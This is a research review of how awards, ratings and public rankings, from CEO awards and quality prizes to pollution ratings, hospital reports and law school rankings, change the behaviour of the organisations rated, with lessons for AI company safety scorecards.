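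The rise in absences in March suggests that ending an award can do harm even if the award never did any good. The laundry's executives dropped their scheme after less than a year because they felt it rewarded behaviour they should be able to expect, and the students seem to have taken their award as a sign that the school didn't expect such good attendance. People have less to miss after a one-off award that nobody was promised. The effect of the Wikipedia award faded after a year, but the winners never became less active than the control group.

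These comparisons are suggestive, because the experiments differ in many ways. Only Robinson and colleagues tested announced and surprise awards in the same experiment, and the differences Bradler and colleagues found between more and less exclusive awards were too small to be sure of.

### From people to companies

A company's motivation is that of its staff and leaders, so the closest match to these experiments would be an AI company rewarding its own people for safety work, such as reporting a flaw in a model or checking a colleague's tests. The Ugandan results suggest that this would work if staff believed senior managers cared about safety work. If managers cared only about releasing the next model, a certificate would probably do little.

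This evidence applies less directly to an award that an outsider gives to a whole company. Neckermann and colleagues warn against generalising from outside awards to an employer's own, because the winner doesn't work for the outsider. The same caution applies equally to generalising from an employer's awards to outside ones. An outside award may still influence staff if their managers celebrate it and promote the people who earned it.

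Recognition might also help AI companies recruit and keep skilled researchers, since they compete for a small number of them. A badge kept more newcomers on Wikipedia for about a year, and recognition might likewise help keep people on a safety team that feels ignored. The effect could be far smaller, because researchers with offers from several companies have much more to gain by leaving than volunteer editors do. Keeping a researcher who would otherwise do the same work for a rival would also not benefit the industry as a whole.

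More worryingly for raters, the school trial suggests that a company placed first on a safety scorecard might ease off. A fixed standard offers some protection, because a company ranked first with a C+ can see that it has fallen short. Prizes for meeting legal duties look riskier. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so an award for publishing one would resemble a certificate for attending school, and might lead smaller developers to think that doing so is optional.

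Low-scoring companies might try to catch up, as the slower typists did, but the typists only had to type faster for an hour. Catching up on safety may require a company to hire specialists, buy computing power for tests or postpone a product. The largest commitment that recognition prompted in these experiments was an offer to mentor a new colleague, a role that lasts about three months at the Ugandan bank. Delaying a model would be a far larger commitment. A few executives would make that decision, and none of these experiments studied executives.

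## Awards and good ratings given to companies and their leaders

Awards aren't given at random, so researchers have to compare winners with people or companies that were just as impressive but didn't win. Whether an award seems to help often depends on how closely the two groups match.

### Chief executives of the year

In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) compiled a list of awards that American magazines and other organisations gave to chief executives between 1975 and 2002, such as Business Week's annual list of best managers. The winners ran larger companies with better recent returns than other executives, so a simple comparison would have mixed any effect of the award with selection and mean reversion.

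To avoid this, they estimated each executive's chance of winning from the company's size, past stock returns and industry, and from the executive's age, gender and time in the job. They then paired each winner with the non-winner whose chance had been closest, and called these non-winners "predicted winners". The method suits press awards because the judges are outsiders who, like the researchers, rely on public information. Malmendier and Tate also checked 15 characteristics not used in the matching. Winners differed from the average executive on 11 of them but from the predicted winners on none. The predicted winners had a similar run of success, so a return to ordinary results should have affected both groups alike.

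Over the three years after the award, the winners' companies did 15 to 26% worse on the stock market than the predicted winners' companies. Their profits relative to assets also fell by more, but this difference could be due to chance. The winners' total pay rose by 44% around the time of the award, almost entirely in shares and options, while the predicted winners got no significant rise.

Some winners seem to have spent more time on activities outside their companies. About 6.8% of them sat on five or more outside boards, compared with 3.2% of other executives, and those with three or more awards were over three times as likely as the average executive to write a book in a given year. Malmendier and Tate treat these results with caution because so few executives did either. Winners were also better golfers. More seriously, their companies' profits exactly matched analysts' forecasts about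 3.5 percentage points more often than other companies' did, which suggests that someone was adjusting the accounts. The gap exceeded ten points for executives with at least four awards.

Nearly all the damage occurred at companies whose rules protected managers from a takeover. Where shareholders had strong rights, winners did slightly better than their matches, though again the difference could be due to chance. The award seems to have given executives more freedom, which they misused only where shareholders were too weak to stop them.

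Matching cannot account for qualities that are missing from the data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Superstar CEO Curse* reports that Malmendier and Tate concede that charisma, for example, might attract journalists and also go with outside interests and erratic results. Charisma alone would not explain why the harm was concentrated in weakly governed companies, unless charismatic executives are harmful only when unsupervised. The study also leaves out any extra work executives did in the hope of winning, so it cannot show whether the awards did more harm than good overall.

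Awards from outside the press may have better effects. *Award-winning CEOs and corporate innovation* (2023) also compares winners with predicted winners, and finds that press awards made no difference to innovation. Companies whose leaders won other kinds of award produced more patents, and those patents were cited more, in the second and third years afterwards. Press winners attracted more Google searches and more financial analysts, which may have increased pressure on them for quick results. This is mildly encouraging for an expert panel that wants to honour safety work, but the panel should avoid turning a chief executive into a celebrity.

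### National quality awards

Quality awards go to whole companies, usually after an examination of how they are run. The best known in America is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. These awards recognize total quality management, in which everyone in a company looks for ways to prevent defects and improve its processes.

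Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal's *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?* (1997) compares award winners with control firms over ten years, from six years before a company's first quality award to three years after it. It reports that the average change in operating income was 107% higher for winners than for the control firms. The median gap was 48%, so a few very successful winners must have pulled up the average. Using control firms helps rule out a booming economy as the explanation, but judges may have chosen companies that were already growing fast.

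Hendricks and Singhal used the award as a sign that a company had put good quality management in place, not to measure the award's own effect. Most of the ten years they studied came before the award. Their later study, *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, found no difference in stock performance during the five years when companies were putting the methods in place, then an advantage of 38 to 46% over the next five. This advantage was not necessarily a reward for winning. Quality Digest explains that in their work on operating income, the "after" period began a year before the first award, so it included gains that companies made before they won.

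A company's share price on the day an award is announced can help isolate the award's effect. Management is the same as it was the day before, so any unusual movement should reflect what investors think of the news. An earlier study by Hendricks and Singhal found that winners' share prices rose, but *Revisiting the Stock Price Impact of Quality Awards* (Adams, McQueen and Seawright, 1999) found only weak evidence of a rise for Baldrige winners, and four companies accounted for it. Half of the winners had no unusual gain. State quality awards had no clear effect, nor did any awards between 1992 and 1997. Adams and colleagues conclude that quality management still matters to shareholders but that "the award ceremonies may not".

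The agency that runs the Baldrige award had nevertheless advertised the winners as a good investment. It calculated that money put into them had returned 92%, compared with 33% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Helmuth and Lee repeated the calculation in *A Baldrige Portfolio* with a second index and a later end date.

| Average rise in share price | Up to October 1994 | Up to July 1998 |
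|---|---|---|
| Baldrige winners | 99% | 209% |
| S&P 500 | 57% | 350% |
| NASDAQ index | 95% | 424% |

The winners' lead in the first column nearly disappears if we compare them with the NASDAQ, where some of them traded, and by 1998 they were far behind both indexes. About half of their 209% gain came from Solectron, an electronics manufacturer whose shares had risen roughly twentyfold. Helmuth and Lee then matched 19 winners with companies of similar size in the same industry. The winners seemed to do better than their matches in the year before the award and worse in the year after, as we would expect if examiners tend to choose companies at a high point, but the sample was too small to be sure of either difference.

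Competing for an award can harm a company. Iaquinto (1999), in *Can winners be losers?*, studied large Japanese manufacturers that won the Deming Prize, Japan's quality award, and found that their performance fell short. Iaquinto suggests that companies may strain their resources to win or focus so narrowly on the prize that they neglect the rest of the business. Companies with long experience of quality management before they enter may be safer, because they have less to change for the judges.

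The evidence from China is more favourable. *How do firms obtain benefits from quality awards* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2024) found that winners of the China Quality Award became more profitable, though their workers did not become more productive. State-owned companies gained more than others. *Can environmental awards stimulate corporate green technology innovation?* (Lai, Wang and Guo, 2022) found that listed Chinese companies developed more green technology after winning environmental awards because the awards brought them more long-term loans and government subsidies. The awards appear to have worked by helping banks and officials decide where to send money, so a safety award with no funder behind it should not be expected to have the same effect.

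### Scientific prizes

Scientists are a useful comparison because their output is public and prize committees often leave out people who are almost as good as the winners. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, is awarded every four years and only to mathematicians of about 40 or younger. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, but afterwards the medallists' output fell relative to the contenders'.

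The age limit makes this more convincing. WFDD's *How Does Winning Math's Fields Medal Affect Productivity?* explains that a 37-year-old who misses the medal will be too old for the next one, so the contest ends for the losers too. If mathematicians worked hard only to win the medal, both groups should have slowed down. Ageing should also have affected both. The comparison cannot rule out that the committee noticed something about the winners that their earlier publications did not show.

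The medallists had not turned to teaching, since they took on fewer graduate students than the contenders did, and those students published less, according to Priceonomics. Many had instead moved into unfamiliar areas of mathematics, where a paper takes longer to write. The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* reports that this accounted for about half of the decline in their output, and mentions René Thom, who won for work in topology and later became better known for catastrophe theory. Such work may be worth the drop in papers. A company that has secured its reputation might similarly take on difficult safety research that would earn it nothing in a ranking, although the executives Malmendier and Tate studied used their freedom less admirably.

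A prize can also change how people see work the winner has already done. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this in *Matthew* by studying scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American research funder. They counted only citations to papers the scientists had published before their appointment. The institute's money could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations had to come from the scientists' new prominence.

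Grant's *The HHMI Bump* describes a study that compared more than 3,600 papers by 424 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with an equal number by scientists without the honour. The investigators' papers received 12% more citations than expected. The increase did not last long, and it was larger for scientists who had been less well known and for papers whose quality was hard to judge. This suggests that honours do more than record existing reputations, but that they add least to the reputations of well-known scientists. Customers would therefore learn more from a safety award given to an obscure AI developer than from one given to a famous developer, provided that the jury was willing to choose the obscure one.

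### The companies that KLD called generous

In the early 1990s, investors had no easy way to find out which American companies were good corporate citizens. KLD Research & Analytics, one of the first agencies to rate companies on social and environmental conduct, began to assess large listed companies on matters such as philanthropy and how they treated their employees. It counted a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits to charity. Steven Lydenberg, the main designer of the ratings, hoped that the other companies would then give more.

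*Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) tested whether good ratings change how much companies give to charity, using difference-in-differences on a sample of 379 firms. Firms that the ratings agency KLD had called generous cut their giving by about 25%, from above 2% of pretax profits to about 1.5% (Lewis and Carlos, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). A company with profits of $1 billion would have cut its giving from more than $20 million a year to about $15 million.

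Firms below the line did not respond, perhaps because KLD had only withheld praise and had not criticised them. By contrast, Chatterji and Toffel found that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved. KLD's philanthropy rating therefore reduced giving by companies that already qualified for it, without increasing giving by the companies it was meant to motivate.

Lewis and Carlos suggest two reasons for the cuts. The dominant belief in business at the time was that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so a label for generosity implied that managers were giving away shareholders' money. Managers were also wary of the attention and scrutiny the label would bring. Financial analysts and large investors did penalise companies with favourable ratings, but only slowly. Lewis and Carlos infer that many managers expected the punishment and cut their donations before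 it arrived. The cuts were larger where the conflict with shareholders was more obvious.

Lewis and Carlos argue against mean reversion, the possibility that the firms KLD praised had simply had an unusually generous year. They point out that the gap in giving between the two groups had persisted for many years before the ratings existed. If luck had put companies above KLD's threshold, their earlier giving should have looked ordinary. This is a good argument, and it leaves only explanations that began at about the same time as the ratings and affected generous firms more than others.

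It is less clear whether these companies were trying to distance themselves from the label or just relaxing their efforts. Before the rating, a manager who gave 2% may not have known how much was enough. KLD then announced that 1.5% would do, and average giving fell to about 1.5%. A company that wanted to keep its label as cheaply as possible would do the same as one that no longer cared about it, while a company determined to lose the label would have gone below 1.5%. An average near 1.5% could come from a mixture of all three. Companies made larger cuts where shareholders were more of a concern, which suggests that at least some were trying to distance themselves from the label.

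Unlike publishing a policy, cutting donations by a quarter changes what a company spends, so this is a rare case of a rating that influenced costly decisions, though in the wrong direction. According to BYU Marriott (2022), the business school where they work, Lewis and Carlos do not expect the same result for philanthropy now, because investors have become more comfortable with it, but they expect similar reactions on issues that are still contested. AI safety could be one of these. A company whose investors regard long safety tests as wasted time might not want to be known for the longest tests in the industry, while a company that sells to hospitals or banks might welcome that reputation.

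### Keeping an honour quiet

In a 2018 study, Carlos and Lewis described companies that hold a certificate or a high rating but choose not to publicise it because they fear critics will accuse them of hypocrisy. Such a company may still have improved its conduct to earn the certificate, but customers do not hear about the certificate and rivals feel no pressure to follow. Researchers who count only advertised certificates will also miss some of the holders.

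Even investors may not welcome an honour for their company. Lewis and Carlos studied the first edition of the 100 Best Corporate Citizens list, for which a magazine had assessed several hundred companies. They compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it (a regression discontinuity), so how the companies were selected should explain very little of any difference between the two groups.

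Companies that barely made a top 100 corporate ranking lost 1.3% of their market value on the day of the announcement relative to those that barely missed it, a median loss of $83 million, according to BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just making* (2019). Carlos's explanation is that a company off the list can tell its own story, whereas the one in 100th place has 99 companies above it. The result covers one day's trading and one list, and it measures how investors reacted, not what the companies did next. But it suggests that a list of honours should be unranked. A company with a modest safety record might agree to appear on an alphabetical list of those that passed, but not at the bottom of a ranked one.

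### When organisations try to keep a good rating

Charities responded to praise quite differently from KLD's generous companies, because their donors were looking for it. The American website Charity Navigator gives charities up to four stars. In *Navigating the Notches*, Mayo (2021) used tax records from 2002 to 2019 and found that a rise from three stars to four was associated with a 6% increase in donations, and a larger increase for small charities.

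Mayo detected the response by finding that charities bunched just above the score needed for another star. If they had ignored the stars, about as many would have scored just below that threshold as just above it. Mayo estimates that the response was equivalent to those charities halving their administrative spending. However, some had misreported their expenses, so part of the improvement was not real.

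A pass mark should produce this cluster. Mayo's analysis suggests that converting scores into star ratings changes behaviour more than publishing a continuous score would, but only among the smaller number of charities close to a threshold.

An honour that can be lost, such as a charity's fourth star, gives its holder more reason to keep up good work than one held for life, such as a Fields Medal, but only if the holder wants to keep it. Many of the companies that KLD rated as generous apparently did not. An AI company is most likely to keep up its safety work after a good grade if the grade attracts customers or staff who might leave if it fell, and if its board would notice the work slipping before the next grade came out.

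## Poor ratings and public rankings in other industries

KLD, the agency whose generosity label led companies to give less to charity, also rated companies on how they treated the environment, with criticism as well as praise. The companies it criticised later cut their pollution.

### Pollution

KLD initially covered only some large American companies. In 2001 it expanded to every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the thousand largest listed American companies, and in 2003 it added the next two thousand. These companies therefore got their first ratings because of their size, not their pollution, which makes the expansion a natural experiment. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used it to study several hundred companies. The study classed a rating as poor if KLD had listed at least one environmental concern, such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators,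 and no strengths. It measured companies' responses independently of KLD, using the reports that American law requires factories to file on how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release.

Companies with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions by 0.66 log points more than companies without a rating, a relative reduction of about 48%. The extra cut was 1.03 log points, or about 64%, in highly regulated industries, and there was no detectable effect in other industries.

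The cut of 0.66 is also only about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ from one another. A cut of almost half can be such a small fraction of a standard deviation because companies differ enormously in how much they pollute. One standard deviation is about four log points, or a factor of 55. If a typical company released 100,000 pounds of chemicals a year, one a standard deviation cleaner would release about 1,800 pounds, and one a standard deviation dirtier about 5.5 million. A company that goes from 100,000 pounds to 52,000 has almost halved its pollution, but it still releases far more than the cleaner company.

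Some of the fall could be mean reversion, since a company may have earned its poor rating in an unusually dirty year. But mean reversion should have lowered pollution in every industry, and the cuts appeared only where regulation was strict. Companies probably worry more about a poor rating when it might lead a regulator to look more closely.

Chatterji and Toffel also expected a stronger response from companies that could improve cheaply, and there are many cheap ways to pollute less. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* gives examples from government records. One electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. A chemicals firm had supervisors check for leaks every four hours.

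For the same study, the sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 to see whether a company's emissions depended on how many of its rivals had ratings. They found that emissions were about 6.6% lower for every extra percentage point of rivals that KLD rated. At that rate, ten more points would halve a company's emissions, which seems too large an effect for a rating aimed mainly at socially responsible investors. The share of rated rivals rose throughout the period, so other changes that made industry cleaner may explain part of the result, although they allowed for a steady downward trend and for the rivals' own emissions.

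Companies with poor ratings responded to their rivals' ratings only in highly regulated or highly competitive industries, while those with good or neutral ratings responded in all industries. Companies with no rating responded only in highly regulated industries, such as mining, chemicals and oil refining. Sharkey guessed that these unrated companies did not want to be left behind (Chicago Booth Review, 2015). The comparisons between groups are uncertain because companies with poor ratings made up only about 8% of the observations.

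Sharkey and Bromley's results also suggest that poor ratings aren't the only ones that lead companies to change. Relative to unrated companies, those with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut their emissions at least as much as those with poor ratings did. This is weak evidence that praise works, because most of these companies had neutral ratings, meaning that KLD had found nothing to praise or criticise. These companies may have wanted to avoid a poor rating later.

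Companies report their own emissions, so some of the reported cuts could be false. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that lying is riskier in states that inspect more factories, and found that the reported cuts were no smaller there. The test is rough because it used 2009 inspection rates for the state where each company has its headquarters, and its factories may be elsewhere.

In 1995 Indonesia's environment agency, which had little power to punish polluters, began rating factories by colour under a scheme called PROPER. Gold and green factories did more than the law required, blue ones complied with it, and red and black ones did not, with black for the worst. Nearly two-thirds of the first 187 factories were rated red or black. The agency publicly praised the few green factories straight away but gave the rest six months to improve before naming them.

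García, Sterner and Afsah (2007), in *Public disclosure of industrial pollution*, compared factories inside and outside the scheme and estimated that it reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%. Factories responded immediately, and those with poor records responded most strongly. The six months' notice probably helped because it gave factories time to improve and avoid a bad grade. Owners may also have feared that the agency would go beyond publicity.

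### The World Bank's ranking of countries

The World Bank's Doing Business index gave it a cheaper way to influence governments than lending them money. Bank staff explained in 2005 that politicians and journalists easily understand a single rank, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". They were right about the politicians. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016, covering 26 countries, in which senior officials discussed the index. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted his country to rise from 109th to 40th.

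More than 50 governments set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and they rose 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. They also gained about one place per reform, nearly twice as much as the others, which suggests that they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. The two groups started with similar ranks, economic growth and World Bank loans. But governments keen to reform are more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the extra reforms.

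Doshi and colleagues also tested whether red tape fell faster after 2006, when the Bank first ranked every country. The cost of starting a business was about 5% lower than the existing downward trend predicted, and the number of procedures about 2% lower. The number of days and the capital required showed no clear change. These effects are small and statistically weak, and the test had no unranked group of countries for comparison. It may also understate the index's influence, because the Bank had been publishing the underlying data since 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries since 2005.

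An experiment on investors gives better evidence that the rank itself matters. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person of an unnamed emerging economy. They told some of the investors that the country ranked 30th on the index, told others that it ranked 130th, and gave the rest no rank. The investors then rated from one to seven how likely they were to recommend investing there.

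Investors who saw the rank of 130 gave scores about one point lower than those who saw no rank. The rank of 30 raised scores by only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. The effect of the 130 rank shrank to about 0.6 points, and became less certain, once the researchers allowed for differences in the investors' jobs and strategies. In practice, investors know far more than five facts about a country, so the effect on their decisions is probably smaller.

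The unnamed country was India, which did rank around 130th when Narendra Modi's government made the index a priority. Within about a month of Modi's announcement, officials had published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and the government cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. India climbed 30 places in a single year and entered the top 100, and Modi gave a major speech about it. His chief opponent, Rahul Gandhi, replied that the government listened to outsiders and should instead ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

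The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index mostly scored countries' written rules. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared the Bank's measures with firms' own accounts and found little relation between them. Some firms in countries with poor ranks got construction permits faster than firms in countries with good ones. The Bank abandoned the index in 2021 after investigators found that staff had manipulated data for some countries. The ranking is thus strong evidence that governments will change policies to improve their rank, but much weaker evidence that practice changes too.

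### Workplace safety

Publicity about one organisation can also change how others behave. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, began to issue press releases about employers that broke safety rules. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains that OSHA did this for any violation with a fine of at least $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 would appear in a press release while one fined $39,000 would not, though their offences were probably similar.

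*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how OSHA's press releases affected other workplaces. After a press release, those workplaces complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance as from one press release. JLC's *Study*, an article for the building trade, puts that improvement at 73%. The comparison would be misleading if inspectors had deliberately set fines on one side of the cutoff, for instance to spare an employer they liked.

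The other employers had not received a bad grade, but they had learned what would happen if OSHA caught them. Johnson found signs that they were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. An American Economic Association article suggests that press releases may therefore work less well as unions and local newspapers decline, and it quotes Johnson's suggestion that social media could take their place. AI researchers rarely have a union, but they can quit, so a safety scandal at one company might worry managers at its rivals.

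A scorecard is weaker than an OSHA press release in one important way, because the experts who publish it cannot demand to see companies' records. The press release announced a violation that government inspectors had found and punished, and every employer knew that the agency could inspect them next.

### Hospitals

A study in Wisconsin separated the effect of publicity from that of hospitals learning their own results. In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison that buys health care together, published a report on 24 local hospitals. It compared their deaths and complications with the number expected for patients like theirs and listed the best performers first. The local newspaper carried the report as an insert, and some employers sent it to their employees' homes.

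Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, studied a public report on 24 of a state's general hospitals. They randomly divided the other 98 into two groups. Hospitals in one group received private reports on their own results, and those in the other received nothing. The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random, but they were similar to the rest in size and past performance.

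Nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. Hospitals considered bleeding after childbirth a major cause of poor maternity scores. Among hospitals with poor scores, 88% of those in the public report were working to reduce it, compared with 27% of those with a private report and 9% of those with none. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own maternity results as those in the public report, so knowledge alone did not explain the difference between them.

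Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the medical results two years after publication. Eight hospitals in the public report had started with worse-than-expected maternity results, and only one still had them. Two-thirds of the 15 low scorers with private reports were still worse than expected, as were almost two-thirds of the 12 with no report. About a third of the low scorers therefore recovered without publicity, some probably by luck. At that rate, two or three of the eight hospitals in the public report would have recovered, instead of seven.

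One large hospital in the public report weakens this result, because its maternity rating fell from ordinary to worse than expected. After adjusting for hospital size, Hibbard and colleagues found that the public-report group improved more than the private-report group only when they excluded this hospital. Excluding it is hard to justify, since a large hospital treats many mothers. Both groups improved more than the hospitals with no report, so private feedback seems to have helped too.

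Patients did not move to better hospitals. More than 85% of the area's doctors worked with a single hospital or its partners, so switching hospitals would have meant changing doctors. Hospital leaders had told the researchers that the report might affect their public image but not their market share. The report did change their image. Before it came out, 40% of people surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Just afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, and two years later 46% still could. People remembered the low-rated hospitals better than the high-rated ones.

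The hospitals in the public report disliked it and doubted its data more than other hospitals did, and the lowest scorers doubted it most, yet these were the hospitals that went on to improve. So a company that disputes its grade, as Mistral did, may still act on it.

Hibbard and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had neglected other work, since all three groups of hospitals named pain control, restraints and preventing falls as their main priorities. But 15% of the public-report hospitals that explained how their scores would rise mentioned only changes in how staff recorded cases. Hospitals can also improve such scores by avoiding patients who are likely to do badly.

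The researchers think publicity worked because the report reached many people, made the worst performers obvious and led hospitals to expect another. The Alliance had not published a second report by the time of the follow-up, so the expectation seems to have been enough, at least for two years.

### Restaurants

For years, restaurant hygiene grades seemed to be the best evidence that grading works. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards showing an A, B or C. Sales rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83%, the Transparency Policy Project reports, though there is some evidence that inspectors also became more lenient.

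In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that restaurant hygiene grading had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, compared with the rest of California. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that this result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. Ho and colleagues explain that if researchers treat one of those counties as having introduced grades that year, the same method also shows an apparent benefit from grading.

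Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. Grading in Los Angeles might have made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner too, which would hide its effect. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, and it affected the counties that make the best comparison.

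Hygiene grades may still be useful despite Ho and colleagues' results. A few outbreaks cause the great majority of hospital admissions, so the total swings widely from year to year, and methods strict enough to avoid finding effects that aren't there would miss even a large real one. The same problem would make it hard to tell whether a rating had reduced serious AI accidents, which are also rare and might each cause a great deal of harm.

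Grades have clearer effects on things that happen more often. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting them in San Francisco reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. Such results depend on inspectors giving informative grades. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found serious problems in how governments design and run grading schemes.

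### Where bad grades have the most effect

Most of these cases suggest that bad grades affect poor performers more than good grades affect strong ones. The worst factories in Indonesia and the worst hospitals in Wisconsin improved most, and a bad rank deterred investors while a good one did not attract them. Poor performers usually have cheaper improvements left to make. The exceptions are KLD's neutral and well-rated companies, which also reduced their emissions, and Los Angeles diners, who rewarded an A much more than they punished a C.

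Regulation seems to matter more than how harsh the grade is. KLD had no legal power, and its poor ratings worked only where someone else had it. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings should accompany regulation and competition and cannot be relied on to replace them. The Wisconsin hospitals are a partial exception, although the employers who published the report were also paying some of the hospital bills.

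Much of the success came from cheap improvements that did not require an organisation to give up its main business, such as fixing leaks, training staff to respond to bleeding and removing a form from a registration process. None of these studies found an organisation withdrawing a profitable product, or delaying one for months, because of a grade. The studies are therefore better evidence that ratings can change policies and everyday practice than that they can bring about costly safety decisions.

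An AI company with an F can make many cheap improvements, and in California it also faces a regulator. But nobody records its safety each year the way governments count pounds of chemicals or hospital deaths. A better grade would therefore be harder to check against results, and the company could more easily raise its grade without becoming safer.

| Study | Outcome | Size | Comparison group | Conditions |
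|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Toffel | Toxic emissions of companies with poor ratings | 0.66 log points lower, or about 48% | Unrated companies | Highly regulated industries, where the cut was about 64% |
| Sharkey and Bromley | Toxic emissions of companies with rated rivals | About 6.6% lower per extra percentage point of rivals rated | The same companies when fewer rivals had ratings | Poor performers responded only under strict regulation or strong competition |
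| García, Sterner and Afsah | Water pollution from Indonesian factories | About 32% lower | Factories outside the scheme | The regulator gave the ratings, and factories with poor records responded most |
| Doshi and colleagues, reforms | Cost and number of procedures to start a business | About 5% and 2% lower | The earlier trend, with no unranked countries | Changes to formal rules, which may not match practice |
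| Doshi and colleagues, investors | Willingness to recommend a country, from one to seven | About one point lower for a bad rank, no clear gain for a good one | Investors who saw no rank | An unnamed country and little other information |
| Johnson | Safety compliance at other workplaces | As much as 210 inspections would achieve | Cases with fines just below the publicity cutoff | An agency that could inspect and fine, and workers who might react |
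| Hibbard and colleagues | Low-scoring hospitals still worse than expected after two years | One in eight | Two-thirds of those with a private report | Wide publicity and obvious low scorers, but the result is sensitive to one large hospital |
| Ho and colleagues | Hospital admissions for food poisoning | No reliable effect, against an earlier estimate of a 20% fall | Other Californian counties | Rare outbreaks cause most admissions, so real effects are hard to detect |

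## How rated organisations have gamed or influenced their raters

An organisation can raise its score without doing better work. It can focus on what the rater counts, change which cases the rater sees, or pressure or pay the people who do the rating. All of these have happened to well-known ratings, and someone usually noticed signs of trouble years before the rater acted.

### Effort moved to what is counted

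U.S. News & World Report ranks American law schools on reputation, selectivity, graduates' jobs and faculty resources (Good Authority, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*). The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans and staff about the ranking for their book *Engines of Anxiety*, which describes schools that moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high admission test scores. Some schools also placed weaker applicants in part-time courses, which the ranking did not count at the time.

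Suppose a law school admits 200 students whose test scores are spread evenly from 150 to 170, with a median of 160. If it moves the 40 lowest scorers to a part-time course, the remaining scores run from 154 to 170 and their median is 162, though the school still teaches the same 200 students. The scholarships do more harm than this trick because they take money from poorer students. The multitask model predicts much the same result when a rater measures only part of the work.

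U.S. News later began to count part-time students. It and the American Bar Association also tightened the rules on reporting graduates' jobs, so that work in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as work in a law firm. But Sauder told an interviewer that "it's a continual game" in which people find a way round each improved measure, according to GSRA's article about the book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

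Some universities sent in wrong data. The Rossier School of Education at the University of Southern California (USC) offered a selective PhD and a less selective doctorate, the EdD, for working professionals such as school principals. U.S. News asked for figures on both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *USC education school omitted key data for U.S. News & World Report* (2022), the school told staff to report only the PhD figures, and selectivity made up 18% of the score. The omission lasted from at least 2013 until 2021 and made the programmes look smaller and more selective than they were.

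USC hired the law firm Jones Day, whose *Rossier Rankings Report* (2022) set out to establish who was responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit against USC education school alleges fraud* (2022) reports that two successive deans had approved the omission, though the second alerted the provost to a possible problem in late 2021. A faculty chair had already worried about what would happen "if a scandal were to break out". U.S. News relied on the school's answers, so it could not see the problem that people inside the school had noticed.

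USC withdrew the school from the ranking. To let it back in, U.S. News demanded letters certifying the data, signed by the dean, the university's president and the chair of its board, according to the Daily Trojan's *U.S. News & World Report issues letter to USC following ranking misreports*. Signing gives these three people a reason to question the data but doesn't verify it. More than 2,000 former online students are suing USC, and the trial is due to begin on 8 December 2026, according to Farrington's *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (2026). The students allege that the false data lifted the school into the top ten and that USC used the ranking to sell them degrees. USC denies that they were harmed.

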